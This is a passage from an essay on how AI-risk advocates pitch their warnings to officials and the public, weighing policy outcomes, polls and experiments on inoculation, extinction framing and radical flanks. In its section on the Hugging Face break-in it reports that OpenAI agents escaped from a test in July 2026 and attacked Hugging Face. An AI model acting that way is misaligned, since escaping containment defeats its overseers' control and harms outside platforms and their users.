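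As Soares admits, the defeat fits both readings. Cruz and Vance don't settle the matter either, since neither had a vote in California and both raised objections that a franker bill would also have faced. Later events help only a little more. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a lighter bill from the same sponsor, which favours his friend's view. Recent proposals in Congress favour Soares's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, yet it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. None has passed, and Congress is considering them when AI is far more capable than it was in 2024.

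Soares's point about fishiness fits a rival account, in which advocates lose trust by concealing their real concern. An official who discovers that a campaign about one danger was really about another has reason to distrust everything the campaigners say later, including their good arguments. The head of the French think tank describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had signed an earlier call for international "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would ignore the rest. The think tank hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission that spelled out the risks. Its head thinks that officials who adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it will not be able to defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

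ControlAI once ran a campaign about deepfakes, and a critic accused it of exaggerating to slow AI down. ControlAI denies that the campaign was misleading.

This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that officials have reacted this way. Concealment does this damage only if somebody notices it. Many people also lead, without deceiving anyone, with the part of their case that their audience already cares about. The think tank's head, who favours much more openness, still thinks it is sometimes sensible to be less than fully blunt in a first meeting.

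### Who pushed back

Officials have dismissed warnings about AI, but it is hard to trace their dismissals to a clumsy pitch. In September 2026 David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Sacks was attacking motives, so better wording would not have answered him, and if anything a more effective warning would have looked more orchestrated.

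Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind the study of young fields, drew critical press coverage in 2023 for funding fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. The coverage focused on money and ties to AI companies. It fits the account based on concealment better than the one based on bad arguments, although reporters would probably have covered a well-funded network anyway.

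Companies have their own reasons to resist regulation, and would oppose expensive rules however tactfully anyone proposed them. lgonza found that 12 AI organisations had hired outside lobbying firms in Britain, and several had hired two or three. Opponents don't need an overblown warning to make their case, though one may make their job easier.

In Britain, leticiagarcia saw no backlash against Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who had drawn attention to extinction risk. The Labour government that replaced his kept the AI Safety Institute he had founded, renamed it and promised to establish it in law. Labour talked more about growth than about loss of control, but this was a difference in priorities, not contempt for the subject.

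The closest case to a poisoned well comes from the 2026 AI summit in Delhi. An American policy analyst left thinking that talking about very powerful AI was impolite, even slightly discrediting, in global policy circles, because people saw "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea. Some officials had heard the arguments and rejected them, partly because of who was making them. Even so, the analyst changed some minds there with the help of a report.

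Messengers from AI companies have a similar problem. Lawmakers sometimes tell leticiagarcia that chief executives who warn about AI are hyping it to attract investment. The head of the French think tank repeatedly encountered the same suspicion in ministers' offices after Anthropic declared its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. This complicates the advice to rely on credible messengers, since experts who impress researchers can look like salesmen to a minister. ControlAI responds by mentioning Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

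### Whether warnings sped up AI

A different complaint is that warnings advertised how powerful AI could become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. These people listened to the warnings and then built the technology, so this is not a case of clumsy outreach putting an audience off. A more careful or convincing pitch would not have stopped them from building it, and might have encouraged them.

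Altman was writing about a prominent critic of his industry, and scientific ambition and the prospect of enormous profits also drove the companies. It is therefore hard to say how much later they would have started without the warnings.

Politicians can react in the same way. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of advanced AI, Vance was asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares took this as a good sign, since Vance was engaging with the real issue, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race.

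Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, wants superintelligence officially recognized as a security threat. She also wants "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). One can consistently support British AI and oppose superintelligence, but if even a leading supporter pairs the warning with a call for investment, less committed politicians may hear the warning mainly as a reason to catch up.

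Alarmed officials who have no proposal in front of them will choose their own response, and building more AI at home is an attractive one. Outreach to policymakers seems more likely to do harm this way than by inviting ridicule. A specific request offers some protection, but when many congressional staff asked Wasil for draft legislation, Wasil had none.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was a good candidate for an event that could persuade sceptical officials without help from advocates, but many of the strongest reactions came from people who were already worried. Berger told Ahmed that she couldn't believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026),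 issued by the sponsors of three state AI laws, called such behaviour a "warning shot". In September Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already demanded a pause, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described this as the first such call from a prominent American politician.

The Trump administration is a better test, given the views of Vance and Sacks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The task force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That is a real change, though the break-in may not have caused it. Hallas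 traces the new emphasis on AI reform to Coxon's resignation. If so, a person's warning mattered at least as much as the break-in.

Not everyone in the administration has been persuaded, either. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Sacks was still calling the alarm a ploy two months after the attack.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in September asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused. ControlAI had drafted the bill, and such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. Although supporters remain far from getting a ban, the letter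 partly answers the objection that ControlAI's supporters had risked nothing, because endorsing a ban the government opposes is a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement.

The head of the French think tank doubts that incidents can replace outreach. After Mythos, officials became more interested in cybersecurity, but most didn't start worrying about loss of control. On this view, an incident changes people's minds only if they already know what it is evidence of. An official who had never heard of loss of control could read about the Hugging Face attack and conclude that companies needed better network security.

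## What experiments show about weak and alarming messages

Conversations and briefings rarely show how a listener would have reacted to a good argument if they hadn't heard a bad one first. Experiments can show this, because researchers randomly assign who hears which argument. Byrnes's imagined researcher suggests testing whether someone who has dismissed a weak argument for AI risk becomes harder to persuade with a strong one.

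### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that their students had almost never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for the belief, while others read a few arguments against it along with refutations. In a later session, both groups read a strong attack on the belief. The supporting arguments gave little protection, but the refutations gave a lot, even against attacks that used new arguments. This last result matters to the case for caution, because learning to resist a bad argument for AI risk would do little harm if the resistance didn't extend to better ones.

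Many people have never had to defend their assumption that machines won't wipe out humanity, so the assumption resembles McGuire's truisms. But his students received rebuttals along with the hostile arguments, while people who hear a clumsy pitch have to think of their own. Machine learning researchers can probably do that, although in McGuire's experiments writing one's own refutations gave less protection in the short term than reading ready-made ones.

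John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation theory in a 2010 meta-analysis. Compared with no treatment, inoculation increased resistance by about 0.43 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person was more resistant than roughly two thirds of the untreated group. They found no significant difference between shorter and longer delays before the persuasive attack, but even the longer delays were mostly weeks. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people who had played a game that teaches the tricks used in misinformation. The protection lasted at least three months in people they tested regularly, but faded within two months in people they didn't. A professor who hears about AI risk once may therefore lose any resistance fairly soon, unless later pitches remind them of their rebuttals.

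The 0.43 figure gives a rough estimate of the harm a clumsy pitch could do if it created as much resistance as deliberate inoculation. Suppose a better pitch would persuade 30 percent of open-minded listeners, and receptiveness follows a bell curve. Making everyone 0.43 standard deviations more resistant would cut that to about 17 percent. In the earlier model of speaking now or waiting, this is equivalent to permanently alienating 43 percent of the people the clumsy pitch fails to persuade. That is above the 30 percent threshold for waiting when the better pitch will probably come in time, but far too low to justify waiting when it probably won't. The true loss is likely to be smaller, because a clumsy pitch doesn't supply rebuttals as inoculation does.

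Other experiments cast doubt on whether rejecting a weak argument makes people more resistant to persuasion. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) asked students to argue against a proposal for compulsory final exams. Students who believed they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their own view, whereas those who believed the message was weak did not. This suggests that a researcher who easily dismisses a silly pitch gains little certainty from doing so, while one who resists an impressive pitch may be harder to persuade later.

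However, Byrnes's researcher assumes he has heard it all before and stops listening to the next visitor, rather than refuting him. Inoculation experiments usually present the second message to everyone, so they can't detect this. A better test would randomly give researchers either a clumsy pitch or an unrelated text, offer them all a strong article some months later, and record who opens it as well as who finds it convincing. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations would take about 90 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 would take about 400. Field's experiment on experts had about 22 people per reading.

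### Concern and willingness to act

Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested how members of the public react to a single message soon after reading it. The largest set is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

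The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings could still distract institutions, for example by changing what funders and regulators pay attention to.

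Concern about catastrophe did not fall, which suggests that alarm about extinction does not commonly provoke ridicule. But the headlines imitated the *New York Times*, so this is better evidence about alarming messages than about clumsy ones.

Getting people to act is harder. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes a preregistered trial from March 2026. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

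The index is presumably relative to the most mobilising harm, since a score of 100 can hardly mean that every reader was ready to act. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were. What went into the index also matters, because it is much easier to express an intention than to act on it. Social Change Lab planned to measure both stated intentions and actions such as signing a petition, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. More than a quarter of all participants did sign a real petition for AI regulation. The trial covered eleven harms, so each group had only about 300 people, enough to estimate its signing rate to within about five percentage points either way. The gap between extinction and the environment is probably real, but the order of harms in the middle may not be.

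The trial is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because someone can come to think that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe and still see nothing useful to do about it, or feel that stopping a local data centre is more achievable. Neither result shows that people lastingly dismissed the risk. A low rank shows that reading about extinction moved people less than reading about water and electricity did, but it doesn't show that reading about extinction made them less willing to act.

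The trial doesn't rule out effective messages about catastrophe. According to a policy advocate who has discussed the results, reading about the use of AI in war made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction itself did. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a separate experiment that compared stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Both findings suggest that people need to picture how the harm would happen, and a bare statement that everyone could die doesn't help them do that.

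Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Making people angry may not lead them to act, though, since the researchers did not assign anger at random and already politically active people may get angry more easily. But in an earlier experiment with an online petition, *Change is an emotional state of mind* (McLaughlin, 2018) found that anxiety increased petition-related action and anger did not.

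### Why extinction does badly

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death and, when reminded, defend their existing worldview. They underestimate exponential growth, so warnings of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic. They also engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

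The first barrier would worry advocates of caution most, because it predicts that people will reject blunt warnings. It also has the weakest support. It rests on terror management theory, and 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of that theory's central findings in a project called Many Labs 4. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That explains why viewers could relate to the film, but not why they didn't turn away from so much death.

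Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Gates's pilot readers, who were researchers, also disliked an emphasis on existential risk. But the October survey only ranked messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if people found all of them persuasive.

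The message about jobs ranked first in this test but only in the middle in Social Change Lab's British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may explain the difference, since people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. A message can seem compelling without leading to action, so the British trial is the better guide to mobilising people. Neither study provides much evidence about lawmakers, a fair number of whom signed ControlAI's statement after hearing about extinction.

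Warnings about extinction may work better later in a pitch. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to messages as they listened. The firm's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a sequence that appealed to all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show that the order mattered, but listeners at least hear an example before they have to imagine something worse.

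A blunt case was also well received at Harvard in March 2026, when Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence would kill everyone, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, too few to show a backlash among experts. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who walked out in irritation.

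### Reports of falling concern

A long campaign might put people off even though a single reading doesn't. The LessWrong post on extinction cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public engagement with AI risk. It reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as warnings about existential risk increased.

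There is good reason to doubt that the two figures are comparable. Trippenbach and Scala work at the foundation, and their paper cites the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 percent. The paper describes a single round of fieldwork, in June 2025, so the higher figure presumably comes from an earlier poll. Different wording or a different sample could explain a gap that large.

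Other polls don't suggest that the public has stopped listening. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of prominent warnings. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy report for technology companies, found that safety, misuse and loss of control worried British politicians and the public more than jobs did. In a 2026 American survey, 77 percent thought AI was already behaving, or was likely to behave, in ways its developers didn't intend. Progress in AI may explain much of this concern, as it may among researchers.

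### Radical flanks and partisanship

The cautious side also worries that one group's bluntness will damage everyone else's credibility. The closest experiments concern "radical flanks", the more extreme wings of social movements. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments, with 2,772 participants, on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one, and the researchers varied the description of the radical group. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, support for the moderate group rose because it looked more reasonable by comparison.

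Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek, Social Change Lab's research director, and colleagues surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. In earlier experiments, however, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it.

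These results are evidence against the idea that blunt campaigners automatically discredit careful ones, but they only partly apply to AI. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics helped the moderate group but a radical agenda alone did not, and people who warn of extinction mostly make radical claims while using conventional tactics. The participants could also see that there were two groups, whereas a professor whose only contact with AI safety is one bad email has no moderate group to compare the sender with and may assume the sender is typical.

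Campaigners may do more damage by making AI a partisan issue. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether they signed online petitions. They concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. A persuasive campaigner closely tied to one party could do more of this damage than a clumsy one.
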